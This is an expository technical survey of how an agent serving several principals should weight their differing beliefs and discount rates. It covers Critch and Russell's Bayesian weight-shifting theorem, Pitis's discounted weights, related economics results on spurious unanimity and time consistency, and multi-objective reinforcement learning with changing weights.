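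The robot starts with equal weights and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observed colour. The table shows the resulting weights, rescaled to add up to 1.

| Probability of red (Alice, Bob) | Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score: all to Alice | Score: half each | Score: all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
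| 90%, 10% | Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 60%, 40% | Red | 0.6 | 0.4 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 60%, 40% | Green | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12 | 20 | 18 |

With the stronger beliefs, the robot carries out the bet. With 60/40 beliefs, the weights still move, but the robot cuts the cake whichever colour appears, because neither weight passes 2/3. Alice and Bob would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

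Further evidence can still change the robot's decision. In Critch's version, Alice and Bob disagree about the tint that the robot's sensor will report, so the robot could take a second, independent reading. After two red readings, the weights are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, which gives Alice 69% of the total weight, and she gets the whole cake. After two green readings Bob gets it, and after one of each the robot cuts it. Under this policy Alice expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, and so does Bob, which is slightly better than the 20 each expects if the robot always cuts the cake.

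### Why the weights have to move

The general result covers agents that receive observations without necessarily seeing the full state of the environment. Each principal j has a utility function $U_j$ and a model of how the environment works. Let $P_j(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t-1})$ be the probability that this model gives to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. The agent's own choices don't count as evidence, because both principals know its policy. After a history h, a Pareto-optimal agent picks its next action, or a random choice among actions, to maximise

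$$\sum_j w_j\, P_j(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t-1})\; \mathbb E_j\big[U_j \mid h, a\big]$$

where the $w_j$ are the starting weights and $\mathbb E_j$ is an expectation under principal j's own model. The agent therefore predicts Alice's future utility by Alice's model and Bob's by Bob's. The utilities may depend on the whole course of events and need not be sums of rewards.

The proof begins with the convexity argument that Lu and colleagues used for fixed weights on rewards. Because the agent can toss a coin at the start to choose between two complete policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

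$$w_1\,\mathbb E_1[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb E_2[U_2]$$

for some weights. This is not yet an ordinary decision problem, because the two expectations come from different models. Critch turns it into one by inventing a hidden coin:

1. With probability $w_1$, the coin puts the agent in a world that works as Alice believes and where only Alice's utility counts. With probability $w_2$, it puts the agent in the corresponding world for Bob. The agent never sees the coin.
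2. The agent's expected utility in this invented problem is exactly the weighted sum above, so the same policies are optimal in both.
3. The invented problem has one model and one utility function, so after each history the agent should maximise expected utility given what it has observed.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is in principal j's world is proportional to $w_j\,P_j(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t-1})$. Multiplying each principal's expected utility by this probability and adding gives the formula in the theorem.

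In the cake example, the coin is fair, and a red cake is nine times as likely in Alice's world as in Bob's. Once the robot sees a red cake, the probability of Alice's world is 0.9, which is her new weight.

No one has to believe that the coin is real. Critch notes that it links a claim about how the world works to a claim about what one ought to pursue, which many people consider a confusion. He also speculates that someone who combined several outlooks in this way might experience the change of weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

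If the principals share the same beliefs, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are equal after every history. This common factor does not affect the choice of action, so the agent maximises the expectation of $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things the agent never observes, but the agent must still evaluate each principal's prospects by that principal's own model.

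The starting weights never change, and neither does the sum that the policy maximises. The weights move only when one asks what this policy requires after a particular observation. (Critch and Russell present the condition as both necessary and sufficient. For it to be sufficient, both starting weights must be positive. If Bob's weight were zero, the agent could deny him something that Alice didn't care about, and the policy would not be Pareto-optimal.)

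### How quickly the worse predictor loses weight

Suppose the robot takes many independent colour readings before it acts. If $p_A(o)$ and $p_B(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to a reading o, the ratio of their weights after T readings is

$$\frac{w_A(T)}{w_B(T)} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_A(o_t)}{p_B(o_t)}$$

With 60/40 beliefs, each red reading multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each green one divides it by 1.5. If red really comes up 60% of the time, 100 readings contain on average 20 more reds than greens, which multiplies the ratio by about 3,300. By chance, the excess could easily be 10 or 30 instead, which would multiply the ratio by about 58 or 190,000. With 90/10 beliefs and red coming up 90% of the time, ten readings typically contain nine reds and one green, which multiplies the ratio by about 43 million.

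Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the long-run speed for the wealth of investors who keep betting on random events, and the same algebra applies to the weights. If q gives the true probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio grows per reading by an average of

$$D(q, p_B) - D(q, p_A), \qquad D(q,p) = \sum_o q(o)\,\log\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

D is the relative entropy, which is zero for a perfect prediction and larger for worse ones. Since the logarithm changes at a steady rate, the weaker predictor's weight shrinks exponentially.

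A principal can gain weight relative to another even when both predict inaccurately. Suppose red comes up 70% of the time, Alice predicts 90% and Bob predicts 50%. Each is wrong by 20 percentage points, but the relative entropy is 0.154 for Alice and 0.082 for Bob, because green readings count heavily against someone who thought them very unlikely. After 100 readings with 70 reds, Bob's weight has grown about 1,260-fold relative to Alice's. A principal who gives an event a probability of zero permanently loses all weight if it occurs.

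Economists already knew a version of this rule. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) consider traders who share a supply of goods under uncertainty. In a Pareto-optimal division, four quantities have the same product for every trader: a constant welfare weight, the trader's cumulative discount factor, the probability the trader gave to events so far, and the value to the trader of a little more consumption. If the traders discount equally and have logarithmic utility, each trader's share is proportional to the welfare weight times that probability.

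If the robot can cut the cake anywhere, starting weights are equal and utility is logarithmic, this gives Alice 90% of a red cake under 90/10 beliefs and 60% under 60/40 beliefs. In the original example, the allocation jumps from half a cake to a whole one because the robot has only three options.

### An agent that changes its destination

Desai and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions in FrozenLake, a simple environment in which an agent moves across a grid. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not aim for. Desai and colleagues gave the agent both principals' models, computed a policy that depends on its position and the current weights, and ran it in each principal's world.

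In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top-right corner. Each successful move had a probability of 1 under the first model and 0.8 under the second, so each one raised the first principal's relative weight by a quarter. After eight successful moves this weight had grown about sixfold, and at the ninth frame the agent turned downward, towards goal 1.

In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2. This result depended partly on luck, because about 17% of runs in the slippery world would begin with eight successful moves. The agent would then turn towards goal 1 even though the second principal was right. It would turn back only if it slipped before getting there.

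These two runs show what the rule looks like in practice, but they are a weak test because the agent was following a policy computed from the theorem. NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews, two of which asked for more varied applications. The same two reviewers noted that the agent could see its full state in the experiment, whereas the theory is about agents that can't. One of them objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the agent knows both models in advance and chooses its actions by calculation. During a run, it learns only which model predicts better.

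### What the principals must know and accept

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Usually Alice would treat Bob's confidence as evidence, especially if he had seen something she hadn't. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for his information. The theorem then applies to any disagreement that remains once neither can change the other's mind.

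One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. Critch suggests the agent should learn these beliefs, much as existing methods infer a person's goals from their behaviour. But a principal may have reasons to mislead the agent. Another reviewer thought the rule discourages this, because a principal gains weight by supplying a model that explains the observations well.

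The cake example shows that people can gain by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but tells the robot that she considers the colours equally likely, while Bob reports his beliefs honestly. If the cake is red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, so she has 36% of the total weight, just enough to get half the cake. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects only 18 by his own beliefs. The table shows Alice's expected utility, followed by Bob's, for each combination of reports.

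| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each party does better by claiming 50% than by being honest, whatever the other does. If both claim 50%, the robot always cuts the cake and the gain from betting disappears. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that a full theory of negotiation would have to solve.

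People may also refuse a deal they consider unfair. A NIPS reviewer remarked that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. Critch agrees that Pareto optimality alone is too weak, because a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can satisfy it. The starting weights have to give each principal at least what they could expect without an agreement.

The cake bet passes that test if each person would otherwise get half the cake. It treats both alike in advance, but it leaves one of them with nothing. If they object to unequal divisions, their utility functions can include that objection. Suppose any unequal division lowers each person's utility by 10, so that the winner gets 20 and the loser gets −10. Each then expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 from the bet, so the robot splits the cake evenly instead. This works if people can describe their sense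 of fairness in advance. It doesn't help someone who discovers only after losing that the result seems unfair.

A principal who has lost the bet may also want to leave the agreement. Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point of the two runs, using the losing principal's own model, to estimate the reward that principal would expect. In the world without slipping, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal expected no reward after the first slip. From then on, each would have had little reason to stay in the agreement.

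Critch and Russell accept that the theorem's benefits depend on the principals upholding the contract after the bets are settled. If Bob can always leave with half the cake, the robot cannot give Alice all of a red cake. If Alice can do the same, the robot has to cut the cake every time, and each of them expects 20 instead of the 27 they would expect under an enforceable contract.

Designers could instead limit how much anyone can lose. Easley and colleagues propose a modified form of Bayesian updating for investors. It reduces the weight on a poor model exponentially at first but never lets it vanish. A similar minimum for each principal's weight would give a loser some reason to stay, but it would give up part of what both principals wanted at the start. For example, if neither weight could fall below 0.35, the robot would always cut the cake.

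### Whether a bet makes both sides better off

Pitis objects that the outcome is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals. Suppose the robot knows that the cake has an 80% chance of being red. On average the bet gives Alice 24 and Bob 6, a total of 30, while cutting the cake gives them a total of 40. The bet's total is 30 whatever the true probability, because one of them always gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. Alice and Bob can each expect 27 only because they use different probabilities.

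If the robot can explain what it knows and both principals believe the explanation, their disagreement ends and they no longer want to bet. If they don't believe it, the designer could still follow Pitis's suggestion and use the robot's probabilities, but this would overrule both principals, who may then prefer to build a different robot.

Economists have made a similar objection without assuming that anyone knows better. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades. In the first, Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, so they exchange fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they each bet a dollar on it. The trades are mathematically the same and please everyone involved, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while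 tastes can't be mistaken at all. Economists call agreement based on incompatible beliefs "spurious unanimity".

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, and each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Each group expects to win under a rule that requires a two-thirds majority to decide the matter, so everyone supports that rule.

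Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test for an improvement. Everyone the change affects must prefer it, and there must also be a single belief, which none of them has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. For example, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and Barry gives it 30%. Barry invests $1 million, which he loses if the company fails, in return for half of the $10 million profit if it succeeds. The investment is worthwhile for Barry at any probability of success above one-sixth, and Agnes gains without risking her own money. The deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on any such probability.

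No single belief about the probability of red, p, would make both Alice and Bob prefer the cake bet to cutting the cake. Alice prefers the bet only if 30p is more than 20, which means that p is above two-thirds, and Bob prefers it only if p is below one-third.

However, the result depends on what the bet is compared with. Suppose that without a shared robot Alice and Bob would quarrel over the cake and end up with a utility of 10 each. The bet is then an improvement even by the stricter test, because with a 50% chance of red it would give each of them an expected utility of 15. Critch and Russell want to make shared systems attractive enough to prevent an arms race. The economists' objection is compatible with that aim, since it applies only to the claim that the two sides gain anything further by moving from an equal division to a bet.

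One can apply the test without knowing anyone's actual beliefs, because it requires only that a suitable belief exist. But Gilboa and colleagues admit that the result depends on which possibilities one lists. If one adds a far-fetched event in which the bet would make both Alice and Bob extremely happy, a shared belief in that event would justify the bet, even though neither thinks the event could happen. Other economists avoid this by considering only beliefs that lie between those of the people involved. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who do not assign exact probabilities to events.

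Respecting every unanimous preference also has a drawback. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes theorems by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin about a society that, like a rational individual, has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. If its members disagree about the facts, it can respect all their unanimous preferences only by following one member and ignoring the rest. Critch's agent avoids having to follow one member because it has no single set of probabilities for the real world. It acts as if a slice for Alice were worth nine times as much as a slice for Bob when the cake is red, although neither of them cares about the colour.

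One can instead respect fewer unanimous preferences. In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato counts only those that remain stable in the long run as people learn from new evidence, and shows that society must then maximise a weighted sum of utilities. A preference for apples would pass this test, but a preference for a bet on the colour of many similar cakes would fail if Alice and Bob eventually learned how often red comes up.

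Someone who thinks people are entitled to act on their own beliefs may still want the robot to carry out the bet. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine that argument for individuals who knowingly bet their own money, but not for a pension fund that bets its members' savings. The same reservation seems to apply to two governments that share an AI system, because most of the people who would bear the loss had no part in the bet.

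## Weights that follow each party's discount rate

Alice and Bob can share the same beliefs but discount the future at different rates. Harsanyi's theorem then gives fixed weights on their utilities as evaluated today, but an agent that reuses those weights tomorrow may abandon its original plan. Pitis proves that constant weights cannot prevent this in general. The agent can keep to its plan by multiplying each party's weight by that party's discount factor at every step.

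### Always starting work tomorrow

In Pitis's example, one person has two objectives, work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play objective, whose discount factor is 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work objective, whose discount factor is 0.9. With equal weights, the value of a plan is the sum of its discounted rewards on both objectives.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
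| Work every day | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan has exactly one day of play. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, play tomorrow is worth only 0.25 and work 0.27, and the gap in favour of work widens over the following days.

So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow on. If it weights the two objectives equally again the next morning, it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. To carry out the best plan, it would have to remember that it has already played, because nothing else distinguishes the second day from the first.

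### Why the discount factors would have to be equal

The procrastinating agent lacks dynamic consistency, since its ranking of tomorrow's choices changes overnight. Pitis asks whether some other way of combining the parties' rankings could avoid this while meeting the following conditions:

- Each party's ranking, and the aggregate ranking, obeys the axioms of expected utility and is dynamically consistent.
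- Pareto indifference holds, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- The method works for any such individual rankings, including ones with different discount factors.
- Every party's ranking makes some difference to the aggregate, so no weight is zero.

By the impossibility theorem, no method meets all of them if the environment offers at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. A dynamically consistent ranking that obeys the expected-utility axioms has a Bellman equation, so the aggregate must have its own discount factor, $\gamma_\Sigma$. Suppose the agent takes an action now and then follows one of two plans. Let $D_i$ be the advantage of the first plan over the second for party i, measured from the next step. The immediate rewards are the same under both plans, so they cancel.

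One can discount each party's advantage by that party's own factor and then apply the weights, or apply the weights first and then discount by the aggregate's factor. The results must agree:

$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 \;=\; \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

When party 1 is indifferent between two plans and party 2 is not, $D_1 = 0$ and the equation reduces to $\gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. When only party 2 is indifferent, it reduces to $\gamma_1 = \gamma_\Sigma$. The parties' discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the third condition.

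Pitis mentions that a designer might avoid this problem by imposing one discount rate on everyone if that rate were objectively correct, just as Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Pitis leaves open whether such a rate exists.

### Discounting the weights

The proof also relies on an assumption that isn't in the list, namely that the aggregate ranking depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Without it, the weights at the next step, $w_i'$, may differ from the present ones. The right-hand side of the equation becomes $\gamma_\Sigma(w_1'D_1 + w_2'D_2)$, and the same choices of plans now give

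$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

This is Pitis's possibility theorem. With these weights, the aggregate satisfies all the conditions after every history.

If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 1 in the example, the weights after one day of play are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working every day from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. One more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent works. These are the first day's values of 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.5 that the agent has already received.

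Because the choice on one day doesn't affect later days here, the agent works whenever the weight on work is more than 5/3 times the weight on play. The ratio of the work weight to the play weight is 1 on the first day, 1.8 on the second and 3.24 on the third, so the agent plays on the first day and works every day after that.

The rule has the same form as Critch's, but uses each party's discount factor in place of the probability that the party gave to the latest observation. Blume and Easley's condition for traders includes both the discount factor and the probability. If the parties' discount factors are constant, the agent can calculate all its future weights at the start, whereas Critch's agent has to wait for evidence.

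Pitis adds one number per objective to the state so that the agent doesn't have to store its whole history. Each number starts at 1, and the agent multiplies it by $\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma$ at every step. An objective's current weight is its number times its starting weight. With these numbers in the state, the combined reward is Markov again, so standard algorithms apply.

In general, the agent needs to keep one number per objective because Pitis allows a party's discount factor to vary with the state and action. If the factors are constant, the agent only needs to count steps, as Feinberg and Shwartz had already shown in *Mixed Criteria* for sums of rewards with different discount factors. In both cases, the agent does not need to observe its rewards after deployment, unlike an agent that tracks accrued reward.

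The theorem leaves $\gamma_\Sigma$ undetermined. A designer might set it to the highest individual discount factor, or choose it so that the weights always add up to 1. The choice doesn't affect the plan in the example, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. It can matter when someone combines weights from different times. Pitis regards the choice as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

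### How long the agent has to count

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) follows up Pitis's work by computing the plans that maximize the sum of the principals' discounted rewards. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. Each loses $1 million in the year of the expansion and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would like to expand immediately and Bob would prefer never to expand.

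| Expansion | Alice's value | Bob's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years. An agent that reset the weights to equal every year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never expand.

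Under Pitis's rule, Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles every year. Expanding now instead of next year gains Alice $0.67 million and costs Bob $1.67 million, so the agent should expand once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. This happens after two years, when the ratio is 4. An agent that can't count the years does best by expanding with a probability of about 0.19 each year, for an expected total of 13.68.

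The same pattern holds in general. Some optimal policy depends only on the state and the number of steps so far, and after a finite time it permanently follows the preferences of the most patient principal, using the others' preferences only to break ties. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, published in 1994, proved that such a policy exists and gave an algorithm for finding it. Bahmani and colleagues show that the computation takes polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. Deciding whether a policy that depends only on the state can reach a given total is NP-hard, so ignoring the step count does not make the problem easier.

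When the discount factors are very close, the agent may have to count many steps. In one of their examples, the factors are 10/19 and 11/21, or about 0.526 and 0.524, and the most patient principal takes over only after 762 steps. In practice, the agent could stop counting much earlier, because at these rates a reward 50 steps away is worth about a hundred-trillionth of an immediate one.

Their experiments measured only running time, on randomly generated problems whose workings the algorithm knew in advance. They did not test how well an agent could learn such a policy by trial and error. The result also depends on the objective being a sum of discounted rewards. For goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "reach the exit and never touch the wall", *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that using several discount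 factors can make any finite amount of memory insufficient.

### Must a group be inconsistent?

Economists had studied the same conflict before Pitis. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The couple can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, and they choose the option with the higher sum of discounted utilities. Today's option scores 20 and tomorrow's scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10 units. If both options come a day later, the scores are 13 and 13.35, and the couple prefers to wait. Each person is consistent over time, but together they appear to have a bias towards the present.

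Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of utilities has this bias if everyone has the same utility function for each period's consumption and at least two people with positive weights have different discount factors. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies utility t periods away by 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe impatient individuals.

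Giving the group the average discount factor does not solve the problem, because the group can then reject a change that all its members want. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0 and the other of 1, so the average is ½, and utility equals consumption. A change adds one unit of consumption to the first period, takes six from the second and adds six to the third. The first person gains 1 because only the first period matters to them, and the second gains 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. At the average discount factor, the change is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the group would reject it.

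Jackson and Yariv show that a time-consistent group that respects unanimous preferences must adopt the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator. The version published in 2015, *Collective dynamic choice*, states without qualification that every efficient, non-dictatorial method is time-inconsistent.

This seems to contradict Pitis's possibility theorem. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, resolve the conflict by separating three properties:

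- Stationarity: today's ranking of two options stays the same if both are a day further away.
- Time invariance: the group ranks future options by the same standard on every date.
- Time consistency: today's ranking of tomorrow's options agrees with tomorrow's ranking of them.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Constantine and Patience's ranking isn't stationary, so it can't have both of the other properties. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance, which rules out weights that change with the date. If the couple's weights change to 0.5 and 0.8 after a day, the next day's scores are again 13 and 13.35, and the couple still wants to wait.

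Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when each person's weight shrinks in proportion to their own discount factor. They published this rule five years before Pitis, who does not cite their paper. Pitis also derives the weighted sum from axioms and extends the rule to uncertain environments and to discount factors that vary with the state and action. In the survey *Collective choice with heterogeneous time preferences* (2023), Pakhnin likewise recommends describing a group's preferences by a sequence of utility functions, one for each date.

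One can also keep a single, unchanging standard and give up a different condition. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) drops expected utility for the group and instead takes a weighted average of the certain delays that each person would accept in place of an uncertain one. It also describes a result in which a group with one discount factor can satisfy a weaker version of the Pareto condition if it is more patient than all its members.

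Evidence on how people decide for groups is limited. Jackson and Yariv assigned different discount factors to a group of people and had laboratory subjects choose payments for them. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, the subjects chose between fixed streams of payments and never had to reconsider a plan after part of it had happened. The experiment therefore shows only that the subjects' rankings were not stationary, which is expected when someone takes account of people with different discount factors. Millner and Heal find more relevant evidence in a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. The data are clearly inconsistent with a single discount factor and constant weights, but many households' spending fits weights that change according to the rule.

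### Who is still there later

Whether the weights should change depends partly on whom the results affect. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada is impatient, and ten years later she has spent most of her share, while Bertha has saved much of hers. A planner who still applied equal weights would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. They think most people would find this unfair because Ada has already enjoyed spending her share. The shrinking weights take her earlier spending into account, because they are equivalent to constant weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since the inheritance.

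Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers oil and must decide in each generation how much to extract. Here the later decisions are made by different people, who had no part in the original plan. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own standard afresh, though they don't claim that it should.

Pitis has a similar worry about agents that serve people for a long time. If the agent always updates its weights by the rule, the preferences of the first period determine all later weights, and someone whose preferences change later has no influence on them.

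One response is to treat every period as a separate generation and give each a positive weight. But if utilities are bounded, a finite number of early generations can still determine the choice, because the weights of all later generations add up to very little. Another response is to ignore time and maximise the average value over all periods. In the work-and-play example, the best policy without memory is then to work every day, which is worth 3.00 to each day's decision-maker. But playing on the first day would raise that day's value to 3.20 without making any later day worse off. Pitis concludes that treating all generations equally conflicts with the Pareto principle.

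### Two compromises

Pitis's compromises take advantage of how little the first decision-maker cares about the distant future. To them, one day of play followed by 30 days of work is already worth 3.09, so whatever happens afterwards, it is worth more than working for ever.

With N-step commitment, the agent resets its extra numbers to 1 every N steps. If N is 30, it plays on days 1, 31, 61 and so on, and the plan is worth 3.19 to the first day's decision-maker. But within each window, the agent still follows only the preferences of that window's first day and ignores those of earlier windows.

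Historical discounting lets old preferences fade gradually. In terms of the weights, the update is

$$w_i' = \eta\, w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{new}}$$

where η is between 0 and 1 and $w_i^{\text{new}}$ is the weight that the current decision-maker would choose. At η = 1 this is the rule from the possibility theorem, and at η = 0 the agent starts afresh every day. (*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, from 2025, uses a similar fading memory for fair allocation, but its method fades the benefits that people have already received, not the weights on their preferences.)

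If preferences never change, a high enough η makes the agent play once and then work forever. For lower values, the result can depend on the aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, which the theorem does not specify. At η = 0.65, for example, an agent with $\gamma_\Sigma$ = 0.9 plays for three days and then works forever, whereas an agent with $\gamma_\Sigma$ = 1 plays every day. A higher $\gamma_\Sigma$ shrinks the old weights faster, so the new, equal weights have more influence.

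Pitis also calculates what happens when preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the person gradually stops wanting constant play and comes to value occasional play. Occasional play earns 0.5 only after a long enough break and has a discount factor of 0.9. For every η below 1 in the table, the best plan ends in a repeating ten-step cycle with one step of play. The middle columns show what comes before that cycle, and the last column shows the whole plan's value by the standard of the first step.

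| η | Steps of play at the start | Steps of work before the cycle begins | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | 5 | None | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | 3 | None | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 14 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 23 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 50 | 3.198 |
| 1 | 1 | Work never stops | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first decision-maker loses only about 3% of the best possible value, and the agent adopts the new pattern fairly soon after the person's wishes finish changing. Raising η to 0.98 recovers nearly all of that loss, but the agent keeps working for about 40 steps after the person's wishes finish changing. The last column doesn't reflect this delay because it measures every plan by the preferences at the first step. Pitis gives no rule for choosing η, and this small calculation is the paper's only numerical test of historical discounting.

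## Weights set by the user or by the present state

With Pitis's historical discounting, a person's new wishes affect the weights only gradually. Other methods make the weights an input to the policy, so a user can change them at any time. A designer can also write a rule that computes the weights from the present state, or train a second network to compute them.

### A few policies for all weights

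Research on user-set weights goes back to *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005), in which the weights change over time and the agent has to keep learning while it works. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) calls this the dynamic weights setting. Its example is a driver for whom a faster journey is no longer worth the extra fuel once fuel prices rise. Its performance measure is regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return under the current weights and the return the agent actually gets, so time spent relearning after a change counts against the agent.

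Although there are infinitely many weights, Natarajan and Tadepalli expected a small number of policies to cover them well. In an example from Lu and colleagues, three deterministic policies, with returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), are enough to maximise the weighted sum for any weights. When the weights change, Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent stores its current policy with its average return vector. It then continues learning from the stored policy that scores highest under the new weights. With new weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the three policies in the example score 7.15, 7.55 and 5.15, so the agent would start from the second. Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that cannot choose between two piles of hay.

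### One network for all weights

Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent kept its values in tables, which is impractical when its observations are images. Abels and colleagues use a single neural network, the conditioned network. Its first layers turn the image into a list of features. The later layers predict a return vector $\mathbf Q(s,a;\mathbf w)$ for each action from these features and the objective weights $\mathbf w$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf Q$ and sometimes explores by taking a random action.

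The agent stores its past steps and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Reward vectors don't depend on the weights, so a step taken under old weights can also teach the agent about new ones. For a stored step with reward $\mathbf r$ and next state s′, the network learns to predict

$$\mathbf y_{\mathbf w} = \mathbf r + \gamma\,\mathbf Q(s', a^*; \mathbf w), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a\, \mathbf w \cdot \mathbf Q(s',a;\mathbf w)$$

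Abels and colleagues apply this to each sampled step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights picked at random from those the agent has encountered. The current weights help the agent adapt quickly, and the old ones keep it from forgetting.

An ordinary replay memory discards its oldest steps, so after a long period with the same weights it contains mostly similar runs. Abels and colleagues add a second memory, Diverse Experience Replay. When a run drops out of the first memory, the second keeps it if its return vector makes the second memory's contents more varied. The second memory stores whole runs because a reward may come only at the end, and missing steps would make it hard to connect that reward to earlier actions.

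They tested the network on Minecart, a benchmark they created. A cart leaves its base, digs up two kinds of ore at five mines and returns to sell them. The objectives are the amounts sold of each ore and the fuel used, and the weights are the prices. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. In one region, fuel is so expensive that the best policy is to collect nothing.

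In one test, the weights jumped to random new values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved steadily towards a random target over ten runs and then towards another. The table shows the average regret per run (lower is better) during the last 250,000 steps, over ten repetitions.

| Method | Rare jumps, ordinary memory | Rare jumps, with diverse memory | Steady change, ordinary memory | Steady change, with diverse memory |
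|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without weights as input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| A store of separate networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Conditioned network, trained on current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |

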